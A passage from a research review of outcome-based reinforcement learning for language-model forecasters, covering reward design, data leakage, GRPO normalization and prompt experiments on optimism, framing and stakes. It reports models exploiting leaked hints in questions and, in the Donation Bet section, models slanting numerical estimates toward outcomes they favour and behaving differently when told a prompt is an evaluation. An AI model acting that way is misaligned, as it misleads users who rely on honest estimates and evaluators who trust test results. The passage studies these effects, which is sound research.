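The model may remember the outcome from its original training text. *AlphaBet* rules this out by starting from a model released on 28 July 2025 and using forecast dates from 1 August onwards. Chandak and colleagues were less certain because the developer of their base model, Qwen3, has not said when the model's training text ends. They trained it on questions that resolved between January 2024 and its release in April 2025, accepted that it might know some answers, and tested it only on later events.

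The wording of a question can also give the answer away. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. When they trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasts, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more.

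News is harder to control because publishers update old articles and search engines may rank results using later information. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites and excluded anything published in the month before a question's resolution date.

Turtel and colleagues allowed only headlines dated before the forecast date, in both training and testing. Every test forecast is dated after the last training question resolved, so the model could not learn from training outcomes what happened after a test forecast. They also had OpenAI's o3 check the test set for headlines containing information that nobody should have had on the forecast date, and they removed the questions it flagged.

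Turtel and colleagues also kept only test questions that were originally due to close by the time they built the data set, to prevent a less obvious leak. Suppose a trainer collects resolved questions in summer 2025, including some that ask whether a company will be sold before 2027. These questions can have resolved by then only if the company has already been sold, so every one in the data has the answer "yes". A model could score well on them by noticing the distant deadline.

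They did not apply these three precautions to the training questions. If the training set contains many questions with distant deadlines, the model could learn to overestimate how likely such events are. For sales, product launches and peace agreements, this error would look like optimism, but it would come from how the trainer selected the questions.

### Choosing the reward

For yes-or-no questions, the usual reward is the negative Brier score. *AlphaBet* sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so its scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the usual Brier score for yes-or-no forecasts.

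Open-ended questions need a different reward, because the model has to choose an answer as well as a probability. Let q be the model's stated confidence in its answer, and let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The table compares three rewards. The last column gives the average reward when the model states its confidence honestly, so that q = p.

| Reward | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong | Average with honest confidence |
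|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 1 | 0 | p |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p² |
| Twice correctness minus the Brier score | 2 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p + p² |

Damani and colleagues used the second reward. Chandak and colleagues tested it on forecasting questions and found that it discouraged guesses on hard ones. A best guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. After training with this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

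Chandak and colleagues therefore added a separate term for correctness to the Brier score. With this term, the same 10% guess earns an average of 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, q, so a model still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. For yes-or-no questions, they used the Brier score alone.

Trainers also need to penalize answers that contain no usable probability. The penalty has to exceed 0.25, the worst Brier score an honest forecaster can expect. Otherwise the model would lose nothing by refusing to answer whenever it thought the chances were even. Turtel and colleagues give answers without a usable probability a score of 1 during training, the same as a forecast of 100% for an event that does not happen.

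Some models trained without further safeguards began to produce nonsense. One answer about the American football player Patrick Mahomes switched back and forth between English and Chinese. In their larger runs, Turtel and colleagues therefore deducted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. They could also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. Unlike a plain format check, this bonus could distort the probabilities if the scorer gave higher marks to explanations that sounded confident or encouraging.

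### Why the Brier score trains more stably

The log score is also strictly proper, but the Thinking Machines post reports that training was more stable with the Brier score. The post suggests that this could be because the Brier score has a limited range, which makes the updates less noisy.

Suppose an event happens after two rollouts gave it probabilities of 0.1% and 10%. Their log scores are −6.9 and −2.3, so each is 2.3 from the average. On a less surprising question, where the rollouts gave 40% and 60%, each log score is only 0.2 from the average. The surprising question therefore has about eleven times as much influence on the update. With the Brier score, each rollout is about 0.1 from the average on both questions, so one surprise cannot dominate an update.

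A trainer can limit the log score by treating every probability below some minimum as equal to that minimum. *AlphaBet* sets the minimum at 0.1%, so the score never falls below −6.9. But the rule is then no longer strictly proper, because if an event has a 0.05% chance, reporting zero earns a slightly better expected score than reporting 0.05%. This flaw is tiny, and the paper's experiments show that training with the limited log score can work. The Brier-trained model still scored slightly better, even when the researchers graded both models by log score.

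The more stable rule only lightly penalizes inflated estimates of rare events, such as a 6% estimate for a cure that has a 1% chance of working.

### Updating the model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get that rollout's *advantage*. In the earlier example of a company that failed, the forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% have advantages of 0.115, 0.085, 0.035 and −0.235. The update applies a rollout's advantage to all of its text, including the reasoning. The update can therefore reinforce hopeful reasoning that led to a lucky forecast, although over many questions it should discourage it if the reasoning makes forecasts worse.

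GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Turtel and colleagues set the limit so that the model gains nothing further once a piece of text is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. They sample four rollouts for each question, Thinking Machines samples eight, as do Chandak and colleagues, and *AlphaBet* samples sixteen.

Researchers disagree about how often a model should see the same question. Turtel and colleagues trained on each question once, in date order, because they found that repetition led the model to memorize outcomes. A memorized outcome, like a leaked one, lets a model score well without any judgment. Chandak and colleagues trained on each question five times and found no notable difference between chronological and random order. The two groups used different data, models and question types, so it is unclear which difference explains their disagreement.

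### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the target

*AlphaBet* proves that, for a fixed set of evidence, subtracting the group's average reward leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and only makes the update slightly smaller, by one sixteenth in a group of sixteen. But standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the probability the model learns to report.

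Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the rollouts give a forecast of 65% while the other half give 75%. If the event happens, the 75% forecast has the better Brier score, 0.0625 against 0.1225, a lead of 0.06. If it doesn't happen, the 75% forecast has the worse score, 0.5625 against 0.4225, a deficit of 0.14. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the lead is 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 and the deficit is 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042. These cancel, so the forecasts stay centred on the true probability.

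Dividing by the standard deviation makes the lead of 0.06 and the deficit of 0.14 the same size, so the size of the error no longer affects training, as with ranked pairs of forecasts. The higher forecast now wins by a fixed amount 70% of the time and loses by that amount 30% of the time, so training pushes the reports upwards.

*AlphaBet* calculates the probability that the divided reward favours, in its Proposition 2. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of the rollouts' scores when that outcome occurs, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the reports cluster closely around 0.7 with a standard deviation of s, the Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 2 × 0.3 × s = 0.6s when the event happens and 2 × 0.7 × s = 1.4s when it does not. The s cancels, and the effective target is

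(0.7 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.6 + 0.3 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 0.845.

The model therefore learns to report about 85% when the true probability is 70%. This calculation assumes the reports differ only slightly and the group of rollouts is large. It also leaves out the small constant GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

The target also moves as the model's reports approach it. Once the reports cluster around 85%, the same calculation gives a target of 93%. While the approximation holds, the target stays more extreme than the current reports, moving them towards 100% for events more likely than not and towards zero for events less likely than not. The proposition describes a single update from a fixed set of evidence, so it can't be used to predict exactly where a full training run will end. With three or more outcomes, the division can flatten the probabilities instead of sharpening them.

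Experimental results match the calculation for yes-or-no questions. When Turtel and colleagues trained with standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, only 7.9% were. In one forecast, the standard version gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, although its reasoning described this as very unlikely. A controlled comparison in *AlphaBet* found that the division made the probabilities worse but left the model about as good at picking the most likely outcome. Chandak and colleagues also leave out the division, as does Thinking Machines.

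The error from this division depends on which outcome is more likely, regardless of which one anyone wants. It would make a model too optimistic about likely good news and too pessimistic about unlikely good news. Removing the division therefore corrects a source of overconfidence but doesn't train the model to ignore a user's hopes.

### What the training questions contain

Like the sample prompts described earlier, other published prompts contain little sign that the user hopes for a particular outcome. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, an undated set of instructions for training a forecaster, includes its complete prompt. The prompt contains the event, the outcome in question, background articles, the rules for settling the question, the closing time and a request for only a number between 0 and 1. The example is about a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid,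 but it doesn't mention a supporter, a bet or a person asking the question.

*AlphaBet* uses a system prompt that addresses the model as an expert forecasting agent, tells it to rely on the question and the evidence it finds, and warns that "both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you." This prompt does not describe a user either.

Chandak and colleagues' question-writing instructions call for questions relevant to a large number of people, and when several questions from an article are acceptable, a model selects the one with the widest impact. These criteria disfavor personal matters, so a question about whether one woman's savings are safe in a small company would probably be excluded. Names of people make up about 45% of the answers and locations another 20%.

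Many of these events still matter to people. One example in the Thinking Machines post is whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, and most readers would hope it doesn't. But the prompts don't pair a user who wants an event with another who dreads the same event.

Chandak and colleagues note that Manifold, another prediction market, has an unusually large share of questions about its users' personal lives. They used 20,000 Manifold questions in one experiment, though not for their final model. People who wrote questions about their own lives may well have hoped for particular answers, but the model would be exposed to those hopes only if the questions expressed them.

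The wording of the questions varies little too. In the Thinking Machines recipe, the football match becomes three questions, one for each team and one for a draw, and the reward scores each answer separately. The three probabilities should add up to 100%, but the reward doesn't compare them. The recipe also doesn't pair the question of whether Real Madrid will win with the question of whether it will fail to win, which would directly expose a framing effect.

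A conversation with an investor therefore differs from the training prompts in more than the mention of her savings. She probably won't supply dated articles or rules for settling the question, and she won't remind the model that someone will score its answer. The *AlphaBet* prompt also instructs the model to consider what would have to be true for its forecast to be wrong, as a check on confirmation bias. If an investor's hopes didn't affect a trained model's forecast under that prompt, the instruction might be part of the reason, so a convincing test would also need to pose the question in an ordinary conversation.

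## Training experiments: changes in accuracy and calibration

In most of the published experiments, training on resolved questions improves forecasts in general. The training prompts in these studies rarely mention a stake in the outcome, so the test scores cannot show directly whether a stake still changes the forecasts after training. The studies use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row of the table.

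| Study | Model | Training questions | Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | over 100,000 | 1,265 Polymarket questions | Brier score, lower is better | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | baseline score, higher is better | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 | 230 Forecast-Dojo events | Brier score from 0 to 2, lower is better | 0.731 | 0.626 |
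| *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 | 343 FutureX questions | Brier score from 0 to 2, lower is better | 0.612 | 0.528 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 207 open-ended questions from *The Guardian* | correctness minus Brier score, higher is better | −0.009 | 0.086 |

### Gains on prediction-market questions

The Polymarket study's figures differ between versions, and those given here are from the July 2025 revision. Turtel and colleagues also published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year. Training reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.062. On the same questions, OpenAI's o1, a much larger general model, had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.151 and 0.043 for the Polymarket price. Training closed about two fifths of the gap in Brier score between the small model and the market. The remaining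 calibration error is smaller than it looks, because with 1,265 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

The trained model's score of 0.190 comes from an ensemble that combines seven forecasts for each question, which improves accuracy even without training. If single forecasts scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of ten points, averaging seven of them improves the expected Brier score by about 0.009. Training probably still accounts for most of the gain, because a single model trained on 10,000 questions reached 0.199. A version trained on the larger set using GRPO without the standard-deviation division reached 0.192, with an ECE of 0.054, and the paper does not list that version as an ensemble. Averaging could not remove the investor's extra ten points, because all seven forecasts would contain them.

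Turtel and colleagues also simulated one-share bets against the market price. The ensemble made $52 on bets that cost $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ensemble's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When market prices strongly favored one outcome, the bets did no better than chance. The trained model was most useful when the evidence was evenly balanced, which is also when wishful thinking can most influence a forecast.

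Mantic tested its model on questions from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments. The site's baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and certainty in the right outcome scores 100. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, which means that the geometric mean of p rose from about 65% to 69%. This put the model marginally ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison.

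Research and tools made more difference than training. Without Mantic's prepared research and its tools for constructing forecasts, the model gained only three points from training and never reached the score that the fully equipped model had before training. Leakage is also a risk because, according to Thinking Machines, the training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament. The model was not trained on the test questions, but questions about later events can reveal earlier outcomes. For example, if a training question from the autumn names a country's new prime minister, the model can infer who probably won the election in the spring.

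### Better evidence and better probabilities

*AlphaBet* trains GLM-4.5-Air, which began with a Brier score of 0.731 on Forecast-Dojo, a collection of Polymarket events with dated news. That was only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every possible outcome the same probability. After training, it scored 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624, and its most likely outcome was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. The prediction-market crowd still forecast much better. In geometric mean, the trained model gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it, up from about half before training.

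The researchers tested how much of the gain came from better articles and how much from better probabilities. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set, and from no articles, without further searching. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecasting model | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
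|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The better articles improve the score by about 0.015, and the trained forecaster's better probabilities improve it by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total gain. The improvement in search from training does not depend on the model's own habits, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast slightly better from the articles that the trained model found.

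The large gain in reporting probably reflects a general drop in the model's overconfidence. In the column without articles, the untrained model did worse than equal probabilities would have done, and training improved its score by 0.035, more than half of the reporting gain. The hopeful view would also predict a large gain in reporting, since a model can most easily slant a forecast to please an investor when it turns evidence into a number. But a general drop in overconfidence could bring the forecasts for the investor and the neutral user closer to the truth and still leave most of the difference between them.

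Forecasting each event on several dates also helped. Keeping only one date per event worsened the trained model's score from 0.626 to 0.668. The advantage of several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

### Comparing rewards

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same questions with three different rewards. They measured accuracy and a score equal to correctness minus the Brier score, which is always 0 for an answer given with zero confidence. Rewarding correctness alone left the model with a negative score, so it would have scored higher by giving every answer with zero confidence. Rewarding the score improved both measures. Adding a separate correctness term to that reward gave the highest accuracy and an equally good score.

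Much of the score gain in the first table's run came from calibration. Accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 22.4%, while the score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. A model that is right 22.4% of the time and always states 22.4% confidence would score 0.224², or 0.05. The trained model scored higher, so it must have given more confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

Chandak and colleagues trained their final model on all 52,183 open-ended questions and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They tested it on 302 new open-ended questions about events from May to August 2025. It scored better than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, although some larger models named the right answer more often. The method also worked on models from other developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which started with low accuracy, gained 25 percentage points.

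Outside forecasting, Damani and colleagues found that training a model for calibration as well as correctness reduced its accuracy only slightly. On questions about facts spread over several paragraphs, a model trained for correctness alone answered 63.0% correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. When the reward also included a Brier score for the stated confidence, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03.

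A good reward can still produce bad forecasts if the update distorts it. In *AlphaBet*, training with standard GRPO and the log score as the reward worsened the model's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.779. With the same reward but without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the score improved to 0.687. When outcome training fails, the cause may therefore be the update rather than the use of outcomes.

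### Single outcomes and known probabilities

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate an American football team's chance of winning during a game, and compared it with the betting market. Rewarding the model for matching what happened damaged its calibration. They attribute this to the noise in a single outcome, and they also found that the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

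To fix this, they trained the model to predict the share of past games won from the same state of play instead of the actual outcome. They also avoided training on the reasoning text, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding that text from the update. The model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without this training.

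Training on the past win rate avoids the noise of single outcomes. If teams in a certain position have won 80% of the time and the model reports 85%, training on the win rate lowers the report slightly every time, while training on actual outcomes lowers it only on average.

However, the trained model only matched the Brier scores of the frontier model and a simple table of past win rates. Since the frontier model was less well calibrated, it was presumably better at distinguishing likely wins from unlikely ones. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information from the game. Few other subjects have so many comparable cases. For example, an investor who has put her savings into a company has no record of earlier companies with the same product, managers and debts.

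A simulation by Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, compares the two kinds of target directly. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the percentage chance of an event. He trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, in three ways:

- The first reward depended on the squared distance between the model's number and the correct answer, as if the trainer knew the true probability.
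- For the second, a program drew an outcome of 0 or 100 with that probability, and the reward depended on the distance to the outcome.
- The third rewarded only correct formatting.

After 512 problems, the model trained on true probabilities gave the correct number about 75% of the time. The model trained on outcomes was correct about 65% of the time, no better than the model rewarded only for its formatting, which scored 67.5%.

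Levy's simulation supports only the claim that a model learns faster from known probabilities than from outcomes. The model appeared to learn nothing from outcomes, but Levy had used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, and in a note dated October 2026 he writes that this weakens his outcome-based results. The division pushes a report of 70% towards 85% and beyond, which would count as wrong in this test even without noise. He also used far fewer outcomes than the experiments that succeeded. The same doubt applies to another of his experiments, in which models trained on resolved questions ended up answering 50% to everything.

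Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so Levy used the prices of 512 Polymarket questions as a substitute. Training brought Qwen 2.5 1.5B's forecasts much closer to these prices, and closer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts were. This measures agreement with traders, not accuracy. Training on prices could also introduce its own desirability effect. If traders bid up the price of outcomes they hope for, a model trained on that price will learn their optimism.

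### Transfer to other kinds of question

On six unfamiliar sets of questions, Damani and colleagues' training roughly halved the average ECE. Training for correctness alone raised it from 0.40 to 0.46, so the improvement did not come from reinforcement learning in itself. Their training also raised the probability that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one from 0.54, barely above chance, to 0.68, so it did more than lower the model's stated confidence across the board.

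Chandak and colleagues found that training their model to forecast news events also improved its calibration on questions with settled answers. The model was better calibrated on obscure facts and on two collections of academic questions, with no articles to consult. They suggest using the improved calibration to reduce false claims, for example by having the model say that it does not know whenever its confidence is below 10%.

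Training on one question format transferred less well to the other. When Chandak and colleagues trained on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, the model's score on open-ended questions rose only from −0.009 to 0.004, compared with 0.086 after training on open-ended questions. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus. Training on a mixture gave the best balance of performance across the two formats.

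*AlphaBet* repeated Chandak and colleagues' method on GLM-4.5-Air, using newly generated questions, with mixed results. On FutureX, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583. On Forecast-Dojo, it worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, although accuracy rose slightly. The model had learned from articles chosen in advance, and when it had to search for itself, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. The scoring may also have put it at a disadvantage, because the model stated a probability for only one answer and the rest was divided equally among the other outcomes, however unlikely some of them were.

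If most of the gain can be lost when questions change from open-ended to yes-or-no, improvement on impersonal news questions is weak evidence that a model will also improve in a conversation with an investor.

### Signed errors and stakes

None of these studies reports results separately for outcomes that people hope for and outcomes they fear. Turtel and colleagues give accuracy, calibration and simulated profit for all questions together. The Thinking Machines post reports average scores and no separate measure of calibration. *AlphaBet* divides its results by the time left before an event closes, and Chandak and colleagues divide theirs by month and question type. None of the four measures that Damani and colleagues use distinguishes optimistic errors from pessimistic ones. The abstract of the football study mentions only calibration and the Brier score.

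A calibration graph in Levy's appendix comes closest to showing the direction of the errors. DeepSeek R1's forecasts between 60% and 70%, about a fifth of all its forecasts, were too high, since only about half of those events happened. But Levy had not trained this model to forecast, and "yes" is not always the outcome that people want.

Pooled scores do not show whether outcome training removes motivated bias. A ten-point bias on every forecast adds 0.01 to the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues report an improvement of 0.025, which could include the removal of such a bias, but the trained model's remaining gap with the market is 0.039, which could still include one. The ECE cannot settle the matter either, because optimistic and pessimistic errors can cancel within a bin. A better average also does not guarantee progress on every fault. Chandak and colleagues' model became less consistent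 about an event and its opposite even as its forecasts improved overall.

These forecasts cannot show how a user's stake affects the models' estimates, because the prompts do not contain one. Researchers could use them to test whether the models favour events that most people would welcome, by measuring calibration separately for welcome and unwelcome events. If the 1,265 Polymarket questions divided equally between the two groups, the difference between the groups' errors would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to detect a ten-point difference. If only 400 questions had a clearly welcome or unwelcome outcome, the margin would be between eight and nine points, and researchers could easily miss a moderate bias.

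## Prompt experiments: measured effects of stakes and wording

Researchers have used paired prompts to measure the effects of stakes and wording. They tested general-purpose assistants and base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. None is known to be a dedicated forecaster trained on outcomes, though some of the assistants may have had a little forecasting practice, since developers seldom publish everything that goes into post-training. The results below are best read as measurements of the effects that outcome training would have to remove.

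### Asking about success and failure separately

*OptimismBench* consists of 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, new businesses, exercise habits and public policies. Each model estimates the probability of success and, in a separate conversation, the probability of failure. One scenario describes a student who has attended most classes and reviewed the material but still finds some topics unfamiliar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, so the Skew for this pair is

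72 − (100 − 20) = −8.

This pessimistic result was unusual for GPT-5.4, whose average Skew over all 60 scenarios was +10.0.

All 16 models in the main test had an average Skew clearly different from zero, and 14 of the averages were positive. The two negative averages were −7.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. The highest was +16.6, for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The subject and language of the scenario made little difference. GPT-5.4's Skew stayed between +9.0 and +11.5 in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian.

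A further 15 questions state the probability. For example, the scenario gives a graduate programme's acceptance rate as 25% and the model estimates an applicant's chance of admission. On these questions, every model reported the stated figure and the offset was zero. The models can therefore answer a question and its opposite consistently when the probability is given, and are inconsistent only when they have to judge it themselves. These questions are also a poor test of bias, because a model can pass by copying the stated number.

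### What a positive Skew means

The formula for Skew can be rewritten as

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

A positive Skew therefore means only that the two answers add up to more than 100. Nobody knows the true probabilities in these scenarios, so the sum can't show which answer is too high.

Skew does not measure optimism in the sense of expecting good news. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of survival. A model that consistently favours good outcomes might give it a 60% chance of surviving and a 40% chance of failing. These answers add up to 100%, so the model's Skew is zero. A model that overrates whatever event the question mentions has a positive Skew, even though it doesn't favour good news.

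Cho and Koshiyama call this second pattern "compound overclaim". The table gives six models' average answers to the two kinds of question. These averages come from a smaller set of runs than the main results, so the Skew values differ slightly.

| Model | Average probability of success (%) | Average probability of failure (%) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
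| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Four of the six models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Three of those four, including Claude Haiku 4.5, count as optimistic by their Skew. They may still be optimistic in the ordinary sense if most of these students and shopkeepers would fail, but the scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check. The benchmark establishes only a framing effect. The implied probability changes depending on whether the question asks about an event or its opposite, and the direction of the change is fairly stable for each model.

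Skew also adds up the discrepancies on two questions, which makes the effect look larger than it would be on a single question. In scenarios about health habits, GPT-5.4-mini had a Skew of +19.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had −10.2. If the two questions contributed equally, the models' answers to either one would differ by about 15 percentage points, not the 30 that Cho and Koshiyama infer for a question about someone's exercise routine.

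One variation, which comes close to testing a user's stake, changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or to a close friend who wants advice. The effect was below two points in both models tested, and the researchers conclude that a wish to please the user does not explain the bias. But a comparison of Skew could easily miss such a wish. If a friend's hopes raised the probability of success by five points and lowered the probability of failure by five, the sum would stay the same.

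Added facts had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4's estimates were 20.5 points higher when a scenario ended with one favourable sentence than when it ended with one unfavourable sentence. For Claude Sonnet, the difference was 25.8 points. Part of this effect is probably justified, since a founder's ten years of experience in an industry is evidence about her company. But it also shows how much a single sentence can change a model's estimate, and an investor can mention her savings in one.

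### Base models and their chat versions

*OptimismBench* compares 11 base models with their chat versions, which is its most useful evidence on training. The models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining data, so any difference between them should come from post-training.

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew of chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
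| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the Skew of all five models in Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four of Meta's Llama models. The decrease was an improvement for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which ended up close to zero, but not for Qwen3-4B, which started close to zero and ended up well below it.

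Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the reward in Qwen's post-training gave more weight to truthfulness and the reward in Llama's to helpfulness, but they have not tested this. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't identify which step caused the change. Models in one family also share much of their training recipe, so five Qwen pairs are weaker evidence than five unrelated models would be.

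The base models are also hard to test because they have not been trained to answer questions in a fixed format. Only about 11% of the Mistral base model's answers were usable, compared with about 60% for the two larger Llama base models. A change in Skew may therefore partly reflect a model learning to answer questions at all.

Even so, ordinary post-training moved most of these models by more than ten points, with no sign that anyone was trying to change this quantity. Outcome training could plausibly do the same, in either direction. Several of the forecasting experiments described earlier started from models that Cho and Koshiyama tested without outcome training. GLM-4.5-Air, the starting model in *AlphaBet*, had a Skew of +5.0, and gpt-oss-120b, which Mantic trained, had a Skew of +6.3. Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, whose chat version was already at +2.1, so outcome training had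 little left to correct on this measure.

### The same facts in different wordings

Models also tend to go along with the wording of a question when they classify facts. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about several hundred cases from law, finance and medicine, each in dozens of ways. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the right category is "courts". The questions include "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" and the same two questions about consumer law. The facts never change, so a model that has understood the case should answer every question correctly.

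The models correctly answered 52% to 61% of individual yes-or-no questions and 48% to 60% of individual four-option questions. But no model answered every yes-or-no wording correctly for even one case. With four options, the models answered every wording correctly in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

This standard is very strict because the average case had more than 60 yes-or-no wordings. A model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer all of them correctly in only about half the cases. The yes-or-no accuracies are also not far above guessing, so there was little consistency for changes in wording to reduce.

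The direction of the errors is better evidence of a framing effect. With four options and a neutral question, accuracy was between 55% and 62%. It rose to between 70% and 90% when the question suggested the right answer. When the question suggested a wrong one, accuracy was lower than with the neutral question for seven of the nine models and slightly higher for the other two. On yes-or-no questions, most of the models were also more accurate when the correct answer was "yes". A tendency to agree with the question would produce this pattern and also raise Skew.

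Larger models were more likely to answer every wording of a four-option case correctly. The rate rose from 1.4% in the smallest of the three Gemma models tested to 14.2% in the largest, and from 4.8% in the smaller of the two Llama models to 31.1% in the larger.

Kim and colleagues allowed only a few words per answer and no written reasoning, and they asked for categories rather than probabilities. Their results therefore can't be converted into percentage points of bias in a forecast. The results do show that a model can be accurate on each wording and still answer the same question differently when the wording changes. A forecasting benchmark with one wording per question would not detect this inconsistency, however many questions it contained.

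### A stake in the model's own estimate

Nobody gains or loses from the answers in either of these experiments. Betley and colleagues added a stake in a task they call the Donation Bet, which includes their question about the spots on all living giraffes. The stake depends entirely on the number the model reports.

The task has nine questions that call for a rough calculation, such as how many tricks players took at Polish bridge tournaments in 2025. The researchers first ask the model each question without any bet and use its median answer as the threshold. In the version with a bet, the user and a friend donate to a good cause if the model's estimate falls on one side of the threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The user still asks for the most accurate estimate.

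A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side of the threshold about half the time. The researchers define

bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5),

which is 0 for such a model and 1 for one that always brings about the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a bias of about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their answers were on the good side. The lowest figure for a frontier model was 0.16, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, or about 58% of answers.

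This measure records only which side of the threshold an answer falls on, so the researchers also tracked how far the successive estimates in Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning were from it. When a high number would help the good cause, the model's median estimate started 8% above the threshold and finished 12% above it. When a low number would help, it started at the threshold and finished 12% below. Its estimate of how many spots a giraffe has therefore depended on who would receive the money, and the difference grew as it reasoned.

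In smaller tests, Betley and colleagues replaced the two causes with other consequences. The bias was at or near its highest when an estimate on one side of the threshold meant that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. When the choice was between a donation and a round of beers, only Gemini was biased. In another version, the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, and the Claude models' estimates tended to favour the user.

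Adding the long instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat product cut the bias by more than half for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Adding a sentence telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation nearly eliminated the bias in Opus 4.7 and reversed it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for an unbiased answer had little effect on Opus 4.7.

The sentence about evaluation matters to anyone who tests forecasters, because forecasting prompts often read like tests. The prompt in *AlphaBet*, for example, explicitly mentions the consequences of errors. If sounding like a test is enough to suppress a bias, a model may look unbiased in testing and still be biased in a conversation with an investor.

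### The developer's stake

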